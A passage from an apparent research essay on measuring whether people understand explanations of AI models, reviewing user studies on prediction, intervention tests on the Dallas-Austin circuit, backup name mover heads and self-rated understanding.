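Baer and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four levels of correctness, defined as how much of the shading overlapped with the part of the line that mattered. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. Afterwards, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
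|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, and accuracy hardly differed between 70 and 55. It is unclear from the experiment whether the drop in accuracy between 100 and 85 per cent correctness was real. With fully correct explanations, some participants did very well and others stayed near chance. With explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Errors in the explanations therefore seem to have lowered average accuracy more by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI than by lowering everyone's score by a similar amount.

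The written answers cast doubt on treating prediction as proof of understanding. Of the people given fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test trials correctly. Of these, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Luck can't explain their scores, because someone who guessed throughout would do that well only about six times in a thousand. Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned to connect the shape under the shading with a class without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. Or these people may have known the rule but been unable to describe it, since an abstract shape on a chart is hard to put into words.

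People who could name the rule were more likely to predict well than people who predicted well were to name the rule, at least when the explanation was correct. Of the 14 people who named the right pattern, 12 also predicted at least 16 trials correctly. When the explanation was 85 per cent correct, only 8 of the 17 who named the pattern predicted that well. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter is of limited use when the explanation points slightly to one side of them.

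People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably indicate how well they predicted the AI's outputs. In the group whose explanations were fully correct, five ratings of the explanation correlated with accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43, mostly because of the people who predicted well. The correlations were close to zero among those with fewer than 16 correct trials, and mostly close to zero in the other three groups. When explanations were 55 per cent correct, accuracy was barely above chance, but 37 per cent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

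Every participant saw an explanation, so this experiment cannot show how much the explanations helped. It also used only one very simple rule. Still, it gives a reason to ask people to describe the mechanism after a prediction test, especially since the whole session took the typical participant only about 12 minutes.

### Comparing two kinds of explanation

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used simulation tests to compare explanations, which is closer to comparing graphs with narratives. The AI classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each. Some participants saw rules, in the form of a tree of yes-or-no thresholds ("is the alcohol above 11?"). Others saw weights, which they could multiply by the attributes and add up. A third group saw rules on some trials and weights on others. The 340 participants each predicted the AI's output 40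 times, then tried 40 times to reverse its output by changing one attribute.

Neither explanation was better in every condition. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. When people had to rely on memory, accuracy with the rules fell to 63.9 per cent for both wines and mushrooms, while people who had learned the weights did about as well as when they could see them. For wines, the weights group was more accurate from memory than the rules group, with 72.3 per cent correct. A test that compares a circuit graph with a narrative could likewise give opposite results depending on whether readers may look back at the explanation.

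The study also shows how the choice of answer key can affect a result. The rules and weights only approximated the AI, so a prediction could match the AI, the explanation or both. Rawshan and colleagues define success in forward simulation as agreement with either. In the main study they chose items on which the explanation agreed with the AI 90 per cent of the time, and they report only agreement with the AI because they considered the other comparison redundant. But a reader who matches the AI on 75 per cent of two-way choices could match the explanation on anything from 65 to 85 per cent. Only the items on which the AI and the explanation disagree show which of the two a reader has learned. Readers could have learned about the AI directly, because they received feedback after each forward prediction.

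The difference between the keys probably mattered more when participants tried to reverse the output. On wines, participants with weights succeeded on 43.6 per cent of attempts and those with rules on 26.8 per cent. Those with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered, but the AI's real threshold could be somewhere else. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how participants reasoned, and found that it succeeded more often when it moved attributes further past the explanation's thresholds. A reader who applied the rules perfectly could therefore succeed under the explanation key but fail under the model key.

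Simulation tests solve the problem of low reliability in short tests because they can include many items. Participants completed all 80 trials in an average of 51 minutes. A 40-item test has a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula, even if each pair of items correlates at only 0.1.

### Knowing the capital of Texas

Applying these tests to the Dallas circuit is harder. The Dallas prompt cannot be a test item, because every version of the explanation contains the answer. A similar prompt about Oakland tests only geography, because anyone who knows the state capitals will predict "Sacramento" whether or not they have read the explanation. If readers get 95 per cent right before reading the explanation, the largest possible gain is 5 percentage points, and a ceiling effect will hide any difference between the graph and the narrative.

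Choosing obscure facts does not help. Suppose the circuit found the capital of the Kazakh region that contains a given town. Few readers would know the answers, but someone who understood the circuit perfectly would not know them either and could not predict the output. The examiner could hand out a list of towns, regions and capitals, but then readers without the explanation could look up the correct answer, which is enough to predict the output whenever the model is right.

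Another difficulty is that an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Hase and Bansal gave readers 16 explained examples before the forward test. Birardi and Paulo cite two hours per graph, so reading 16 full graphs would take 32 hours, although simplified diagrams would take far less. Counterfactual simulation suits circuits better because it needs only one explained prompt and some small changes to it. The table shows four changes to the Dallas prompt.

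| Change to the prompt | Correct answer | What the Dallas explanation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" becomes "Houston" | Austin | "Austin", if the model treats Houston as it treats Dallas |
| "Dallas" becomes "Oakland" | Sacramento | "Sacramento", on the same assumption |
| "state" becomes "country" | Washington | "Austin" keeps most of its support; nothing about Washington |
| "capital" becomes "largest city" | Houston | "Austin" loses one support and keeps two; nothing about Houston |

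The first two changes are easy to mark, and they balance each other because one leaves the output unchanged and the other alters it. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues traced confirms the assumption for Oakland. But readers can predict both results from general knowledge. In the last two rows, geography and the explanation lead to different predictions, as a good item requires. However, the explanation does not show how strongly the new word would favour a different answer, so it does not determine the model's output.

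*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) deals with this problem in explanations that language models give of their own answers. People judge whether an explanation logically implies an output on a changed input, and set the item aside if it does not. The score is the share of the remaining items on which the implied output matches the model's real one. Applied strictly, the rule for setting items aside would exclude the last two rows as questions about the model's answer. It might also exclude the first two, because the Dallas explanation doesn't mention Houston or Oakland, and the reader has to know that Houston is in Texas and Oakland is in California.

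The examiner could keep the "country" item usable by asking only whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Austin" or "Sacramento" after the change. Neither is the correct answer, so knowing the correct answer doesn't help, and the explanation implies that "Austin" is more likely. Many people might choose "Austin" anyway because they associate it with Dallas, so the examiner would need a control group to measure how many do.

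### Prompts on which the model is wrong

Hase and Bansal included many inputs on which the model was wrong, so that readers could not rely on world knowledge to guess its outputs. This approach is attractive for circuits too, because a reader cannot predict a mistake just by knowing the correct answer, and mistakes are what an overseer most wants to anticipate. But it works only if circuits explain mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that they often do not.

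Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied circuits for several tasks. The best-known task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. Researchers had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It consists of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between words. To see what the circuit does by itself, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity of the other attention heads with average values and compared the circuit's choice of name with the full model's.

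This circuit and three others found by automated methods matched the model's output 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent when it was wrong. Overall scores barely reflect this gap because the model made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. The 26-head circuit reproduced just 15.2 per cent of those mistakes, yet it matched the model on almost 99 per cent of all prompts.

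There are only two names to choose from, so when the circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's mistakes, it gives the correct name. A reader who understood the circuit perfectly and always gave its answer would therefore predict only about 15 per cent of the model's mistakes, while someone tossing a coin would predict half. On a test in which the model was wrong on half of the items, as in Hase and Bansal's design, this reader would score about 57 per cent and the coin-tosser 50, so even a good explanation could raise scores only slightly above chance.

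The missing influences can be very specific. Zhang and colleagues extended the circuit by restoring 63 contributions from attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. On a new set of prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the restored parts carried information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the extended circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. The original explanation gives readers no reason to expect the model's answer to depend on whether Tom gives away a ball or a snack.

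Circuits reproduce a model's mistakes better on some tasks than on others. On a task about documenting computer code, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the model's errors and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, part of the gap between correct answers and mistakes arose because mistakes tend to be close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. A circuit for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80 per cent of the model's correct answers overall, but with only 46.7 per cent of those that were as close as its mistakes, and it reproduced 54.9 per cent of the mistakes. On the task with the two names, however, the gap remained after Zhang and colleagues allowed for close calls.

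These circuits are also meant to cover a whole task, whereas an attribution graph explains one output. Researchers could trace a graph for a prompt on which the model makes a mistake, and the graph might capture the cause. The experiments on whole-task circuits don't show how often that would happen.

Mistakes can therefore make better test items than correct answers, provided the examiner first checks that the circuit reproduces them. On those items, the explanation key and the model key agree, and world knowledge leads readers to the wrong answer. A test of these items is suitable for comparing a graph with a narrative, but it would exaggerate how useful either is to an overseer, who will also encounter mistakes that the circuit doesn't explain. To measure that usefulness, the examiner should take a random sample of the model's mistakes and accept that even the best readers may do badly.

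### Prediction as one ability among several

A model would answer "Austin" whether it had memorised the Dallas sentence or worked in two steps. A reader who predicts "Austin" could believe either, so the prediction doesn't show whether they understood the main finding. Correct predictions for other cities don't show this either, because a reader who has only what Mayer calls a rule can predict the answer for Houston, Oakland and every other city on which the model is correct.

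*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that people can reproduce what a process does without understanding it. It compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The people in Baer and colleagues' experiment who predicted well but described the wrong pattern may be real examples of this.

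The best reply comes from Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They treat understanding as a set of abilities, which they group under six headings:

- recognising what an output or explanation refers to
- assessing whether it is adequate
- predicting what the system will do
- intervening on the system to achieve a goal
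- explaining how it works
- designing such a system

On this account, a person who predicts well has one form of understanding, and a prediction test is meant to measure only that form. Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it turns one into the other. But they think accurate prediction often requires some insight into the process.

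They also consider the objection that someone might predict correctly by luck. They answer that a lucky guess does not exercise the ability, and that examiners can detect guessing by asking for predictions on a range of changed inputs. This test can expose guessing but not reliance on a good rule, which will give correct predictions across the whole range as long as the model follows it.

Whether being able to predict a model's outputs is enough depends on what the reader needs. Speith and colleagues give the example of a careers consultant who knows from experience which applicants a company's hiring software will favour. The consultant can give good advice without knowing how the software works, but a developer who wants to make the software fairer needs to know what to change inside it.

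Circuit explanations are mainly for people in the developer's position, because they describe internal parts and not just behaviour. It is useful if their readers can predict outputs accurately, especially on prompts where the model goes wrong. But a reader who thinks the model memorised "Austin" and a reader who knows about the Texas step may predict the same output for every ordinary prompt, and differ only when asked what would happen if researchers switched off the Texas step.

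## The view that understanding shows in predicting interventions

When researchers replace the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California ones and leave the prompt unchanged, the model answers "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A reader who knows that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step would expect this change, while a reader who thinks it memorised "Austin" has no reason to.

A question about the swap measures intervention prediction, the ability to predict what such a change inside the model will do. The argument for asking these questions is that a circuit explanation is a claim about which parts of the model cause a behaviour. It is therefore also a claim about what would happen if somebody changed those parts, so a reader who has understood it should be able to predict the effects.

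### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. People can forecast a storm from a falling barometer reading, but pushing the needle down would not cause one. The reading therefore does not explain the storm, though the drop in air pressure can. Woodward holds that an explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. By that standard, someone who can predict a model's outputs but not the effects of interventions cannot explain those outputs.

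In Woodward's strict sense, an intervention on X must alone determine the value of X, overriding whatever normally does. It may affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with some other cause of Y. Changing the prompt does not meet this standard as a test of the Texas step. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" and the answer changes, the change may have come through Texas or through the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Setting the Texas features directly leaves "Dallas" and its shortcut unchanged, so any change in the answer must come through Texas.

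An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the other variables in the diagram. This is true if some intervention on X would change Y while the investigator holds those other variables fixed. Arrow 6 in the Dallas graph, which runs from Texas to the output, implies that changing Texas would alter the probability of "Austin" even if researchers kept "say Austin" at its usual level.

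For Woodward, a relationship can be causal even if it fails under some interventions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to a certain weight. A circuit explanation may likewise be right about moderate changes to a feature and wrong about extreme ones, so a test question has to state the size of the change.

This theory is about explanations, so applying it to readers requires the further assumption that understanding an explanation means being able to use it to answer questions about interventions. But a reader might understand every link and still make mistakes when combining several, so an examiner can ask about single links as well as combinations to see where the reader went wrong.

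### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The best-known experiment on whether people can predict the effects of interventions used an image-recognition network. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts until one unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers had hoped these images would isolate what causes the response. Photographs might mislead people, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also respond to most photographs of dogs' faces.

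Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They placed a plain square on both copies, in one where it reduced the unit's activity most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants studied nine reference images for the unit, then chose the copy they thought would activate it more. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, who each completed 18 scored trials.

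Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. People who saw no reference images reached 60 per cent, and people who saw feature visualisations reached about 67 per cent. Ordinary photographs, blurred photographs with one clear patch, and a mixture of synthetic and natural images all gave 66 or 67 per cent. The mixture did no better than either kind alone, but everyone in these conditions saw nine images, so the mixture contained fewer of each kind.

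Some simple rules did nearly as well without any information about the unit. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness or confusion about the task probably doesn't explain the low scores. A score of 67 per cent here represents a gain of only about seven points, though it could look respectable in a study without a control group.

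The experiment tests only part of what a circuit explanation covers. The researchers changed the image and asked about one internal unit, which shows whether people know what activates that unit. In a circuit diagram, this corresponds to the arrows into a single box. Participants did not have to predict how changing the unit itself would affect the rest of the network. The results also depended on the choice of items. Accuracy varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two copies of the image differed more in their effect on the unit.

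Because each participant saw only one kind of reference image, other researchers can add new kinds without repeating the whole study. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) closely followed that design with 191 online participants, in sessions of about seven minutes. It compared two versions of a newer visualisation method with the older method and with no visualisations.

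### Repairing a model and predicting its response

People can also intervene on a model's internal features, but success is poor evidence of understanding. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for adjusting features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across a picture had misled the model. In the other, the model predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. All eight corrected both errors, but one fixed the first by trial and error, in four attempts, without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible.

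Only one of the eight participants understood that the tool's slider scaled a feature's activity between zero and double its normal level. Others thought it changed the model's weights or retrained the model. Six participants stated a hypothesis before intervening, and an examiner could score such predictions. Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that measured how people respond to steering, which means changing a model's features while it runs. One focused on whether 12 people found a tool usable, and the other had 190 people rate the emotion in steered text.

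A survey of mechanistic interpretability offers a more general plan for testing people. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose four tasks:

- **Prediction:** people see explanations of a model's components or mechanisms and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
- **Identification:** people see a wrong output and try to name its cause. The examiner records accuracy and time.
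- **Intervention:** people use explanations to propose fixes for the model's errors. The score is the share of fixes that work.
- **Agreement:** several people write their own explanations, for example of one feature, and the examiner measures how far they agree.

The first two tasks include a comparison with people who have no explanation. For repairs, Barez and colleagues define a similar measure:

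$$\text{debugging utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

People can pass the intervention task without predicting what their intervention will do. The CLIP participant who found a fix by trial and error would get full marks if the examiner allowed four attempts. Asking people to write down the output they expect before each attempt would separate those who can predict the model's response from those who keep trying until something works.

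No published study appears to have run these tasks on circuits. Even the survey's recommendations for evaluating circuits emphasize describing them and weighing their simplicity against how much they explain, which an evaluator can do without testing a reader. Barez and colleagues warn that human studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in other fields.

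### Four interventions on the Dallas circuit

An examiner could begin with the Dallas circuit, because researchers have already carried out some of the interventions. The items below cover four types, with the explanation key in italics.

1. Remove a feature: Researchers switch off "Texas". Does "Austin" become more likely, less likely or neither? *Less likely.*
2. Replace a feature: Researchers switch off "Texas" and switch on "California". Which city should gain most? *Sacramento.*
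3. Strengthen a feature: Researchers double the activity of "Texas". Does "Austin" gain or lose ground against "Sacramento"? *It gains.*
4. Cut one link: Researchers block the direct effect of "Dallas" on "Austin" but leave its effect on Texas. What happens to "Austin"? *It becomes less likely, but keeps the support that comes through Texas.*

Published experiments provide a model key for the first two types. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues report the replacement result with probabilities, and Lin (2025) reports the two suppression results in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

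| Intervention | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" | Gemma-2-2B | "Albany" |
| Suppress "capital" | Gemma-2-2B | "Texas" |
| Set a "Dallas Texas" group to zero | Llama 3.1 8B | "Austin" falls from 96.5% to 52.7%; "Oklahoma" reaches 22.1% |
| Set a "capital city" group to zero | Llama 3.1 8B | "Texas", at 93.4% |
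| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Sacramento" |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Gemma-2-2B | "Sacramento" leads at 30.3%; "Austin" falls from 44.1% to 8.7% |

The explanation correctly predicts the direction of these effects. The most likely word is harder to predict. Without its Texas features, Gemma answers with the capital of New York, while Llama still prefers "Austin". (Llama's second choice, "Oklahoma", may be the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the neighbouring state.)

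The interventions differ as well as the models. Arora and colleagues set features to zero, whereas Lindsey and colleagues pushed them to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. A reader who knows about the shortcut has good reason to expect the model to still answer "Austin" after a mild intervention, but may not expect this after a strong one. An item marked against the model key should therefore specify the model and the strength of the change.

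No one seems to have published results for strengthening "Texas" or cutting a single link in this circuit, so an examiner would have to produce them. Gemma would suit the strengthening item better than Llama, because "Austin" starts at 44.1 per cent in Gemma and has room to rise. For the cut, the examiner could adapt path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. This technique changes what one part of a model passes to another along chosen paths, without changing the first part's other effects.

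Items can also cover effects on internal features. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed. Using these results as a model key requires care because, with their method, some effects on features in the earlier layers are certain to agree with the graph, whatever the model would have done by itself. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output the most important check, and an examiner who wants to test readers against the model should do the same.

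### Marking direction, size and confidence

Predictions of **direction** are the easiest to mark. A reader chooses "more likely", "less likely" or "about the same", and the examiner decides in advance how small a change counts as the same. The test needs a balance of correct answers, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, because removing almost anything from the Dallas diagram makes "Austin" less likely. The examiner can add a question about "Sacramento" after the swap, where the answer is "more likely", and one about "say a capital" when researchers suppress "Dallas", where the answer is "about the same".

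**Size** is harder because the simplified diagram and the narrative contain no numbers. Barez and colleagues propose two measures for comparing a method's estimates of causal effects with the real ones, and an examiner could use them for readers' estimates too. One is the correlation between the two sets of effects. The other is the average error, which for a reader who answers $n$ items is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{predicted change}_i - \text{measured change}_i|.$$

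Removing the "Dallas Texas" group from Llama lowered "Austin" by 43.8 percentage points. A reader who predicted a fall of 80 points would be off by 36.2 points on that item.

A reader's mark for predicting interventions may have little to do with the explanation. Removing Llama's "capital city" group lowered "Austin" by at least 89.9 points, about twice as much as removing "Dallas Texas", and a reader could not have predicted this difference from the Dallas explanation. An examiner who uses the explanation key should ask only for comparisons that the explanation supports. For example, removing both Texas and the shortcut should lower "Austin" at least as much as removing Texas alone, because both raise "Austin".

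**Confidence** shows whether readers know which of their predictions to trust. Zimmermann and colleagues asked for it on a three-point scale. A finer method is to ask for a probability $p$ that "Austin" will become less likely and to apply the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if "Austin" does become less likely and 0 if it doesn't. A reader who says 90 per cent gets a penalty of 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while a reader who says 50 per cent gets 0.25 either way. Readers minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

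### When other parts take over

A reader can fully understand an explanation and still make a confident, wrong prediction about the model. A clear example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". In a simple account of this circuit, some attention heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Others then steer a final group, the name mover heads, away from "Tom". The name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Anna", to the output.

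An examiner could ask what happens to the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" if researchers remove all the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues tried this by replacing the heads' activity with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. They measured the preference as a logit difference, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct name. It normally averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Removing the heads reduced it by only 5 per cent, to odds of about 29 to 1. A reader relying on the simple account would have expected the preference to collapse, because on that account nothing else copies the name.

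Other heads had taken over the job. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the most influence and named them backup name mover heads. They suspect that GPT-2 developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

The marks for this question depend on the key, and the explanation key depends on whether the explanation mentions the backups.

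| Reader's answer | Key from the simple explanation | Key from an explanation with backups | Model key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference collapses | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The preference mostly survives | Wrong | Right | Right |

If a reader of the simple explanation is 95 per cent sure of a collapse, their Brier penalty is 0.0025 under the explanation key and 0.9025 under the model key. The reader has reasoned correctly from the explanation, and the high penalty reflects what the explanation left out.

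Readers can also match the model key despite a misunderstanding. Someone who thinks that the name mover heads do nothing will correctly predict that the preference survives. A second question can expose this error: what happens to the preference if researchers change only what a name mover head sends directly to the output, and hold the other heads fixed so that they can't respond? Wang and colleagues made this change to one head at a time, and the preference dropped sharply for three heads. Readers who think the heads do nothing will get this question wrong, while those who know about the backups can get both questions right. Holding the other heads fixed also makes the second experiment match Woodward's definition of a direct cause.

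Wang and colleagues' measure of a circuit's completeness can help an examiner find questions on which the keys disagree. They remove the same set of heads, $K$, from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compare the average preference $F$ that remains:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the explanation describes the circuit exactly, the first term is the explanation key's answer to "what happens if researchers remove $K$?" and the second is the model key's answer. The score is the difference between them.

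An explanation can match a model's normal outputs closely and still predict interventions badly. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup heads. With nothing removed, the simpler circuit's average preference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, or random sets, the simpler circuit's preference fell much further than the model's. The full circuit passed those tests. When the researchers searched for difficult cases, however, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, or 87 per cent of the model's normal preference. Even a reader with the fullest published account would therefore badly mispredict the effects of some removals.

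Redundancy among features is a reason to use strengthening items as well as removal items. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, avoids removal because it understates the role of any feature whose function other features share. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a feature may bypass the steps that would normally activate it, even though doing so can show that the feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour in some context. Strengthening can also push a model into states that it never reaches by itself, so *Many Are My Names* draws conclusions from the direction and consistency of effects rather than from how they vary with strength. An examiner could likewise mark strengthening items only for direction.

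The name circuit is now too well known to be a good test for some readers. A specialist, or anyone who can consult a chatbot during the test, might know about the backup heads without having learned anything from the explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by GPT-5 that includes a backup head.

### Following the arrows

A sceptic could say that these items test only whether people can follow arrows. With the Dallas graph in view, a reader can find "Texas", see that its arrows lead to "Austin" and answer "less likely". The reader could do this even if the boxes contained letters instead of names.

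For the simplest items the sceptic is right. However, the examiner can take the explanation away before asking the questions. Readers must then remember how the parts connect and work out the consequences in their heads, which is what running a mental model involves. The examiner can also ask about combinations that the explanation never showed, much as troubleshooting questions about devices ask about unfamiliar faults. Two examples for the Dallas circuit are:

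- Researchers switch off "Texas" and also block the shortcut from "Dallas". What kind of answer should the model favour? *A capital city, but with no particular reason to prefer Austin.*
- Researchers replace "Texas" with "California" and also suppress "say a capital". What kind of answer should gain? *A word connected with California, not necessarily a capital.*

The first item needs little more than tracing, though the reader has to notice that removing both routes leaves a push towards capitals that is not tied to any state. The second can't be solved by tracing alone, because the reader has to use what the labels mean. Someone who accepts Woodward's account could add that knowing which changes lead to which others is much of understanding a mechanism, so some skill at tracing belongs in the test.

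Switching to the model key would not answer the sceptic. Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs so that the replacement model, after corrections for its errors, gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt. They cannot guarantee that it responds to changes in the same way as the original, and they compare it to an approximation of a curve that is accurate near one point but less accurate farther away. The effects of their interventions generally matched the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

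Attention is one likely source of error. In the name circuit, some heads steer the name movers away from "Tom" by changing where the name movers attend. A graph that freezes attention omits this kind of influence. Readers of such a graph would mispredict what happens when researchers remove the steering heads, whether they traced the graph mechanically or understood it deeply.

An examiner can test directly how much an item depends on tracing arrows by giving a second group of readers the same diagram with letters in place of the labels. If this group does as well on the item as readers who saw the real labels, the item measures how well people follow arrows, and the examiner can replace it or count it separately.

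## The case for reader ratings and automated grading

Testing whether readers understand an explanation takes a lot of their time. If 20 readers each spent half an hour on every one of the first 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, they would need 70,000 hours. Language models can produce explanations far faster than people can test them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that a model can group and label the features of a dense graph for about 60 cents, so it could label all 7,000 for roughly $4,000. Most of those explanations will never be tested in a human study, so any check on them has to take little of people's time.

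Ratings and comments can also reveal confusions that a test's items don't probe. For example, someone who reads that "Dallas" activates Texas "with some help from 'state'" may wonder how "state" can help when it doesn't refer to a particular state. None of the items proposed so far for the Dallas circuit would reveal this confusion, but the reader could describe it in a comment.

These are good reasons to collect ratings and automated grades, but using them in place of a test requires evidence that they rise and fall with readers' understanding.

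### Confidence before and after explaining

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn a seven-point scale, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Then they rated their understanding again.

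People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers have found it in children and in adults, both novices and experts. It is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Readers can therefore probably judge fairly well whether they know the capital of Texas, but are more likely to overrate their understanding of how a model finds it.

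Asking readers to explain the circuit before they rate themselves might help correct for the illusion, but some of the drop in their ratings may be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with the particular circuit. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

The wording of the question also affects ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rate their understanding lower after questions about a device's mechanism than after questions about its function. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works may only want to know how to connect it to a phone. A rating item for the Dallas circuit should therefore be specific, for example "I could describe what happens inside the model between 'Dallas' and 'Austin'".

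### Rated and tested understanding of AI systems

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system that predicted the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with coloured shading to show how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

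| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Only the moderated group clearly lowered its ratings after writing an explanation, and its members spent about 11 minutes on the writing, compared with 7 minutes online. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group, but ratings fell when people saw their results. On average, they answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, when guessing would give 1.86. So a rating is not trustworthy merely because the reader has just taken a test. The study can't show whether the initial rise in the online group's ratings, from 4.33 to 4.75,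 reflected real learning, because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. In the study, 189 people tried to choose the best ages at which to claim Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, a third of them received useful explanations of the correct answers, a third received empty explanations that added no information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help. People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, and earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Yet participants rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. With 63 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in satisfaction, but ratings that barely differ between useful and empty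 explanations are a poor way to choose between a graph and a narrative.

Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement in understanding. In their survey, Rong and colleagues describe a study in which explanations of a system's inner workings improved people's tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood. Circuit explanations also describe inner workings, so readers could learn a good deal from a circuit graph and still give it unimpressive ratings.

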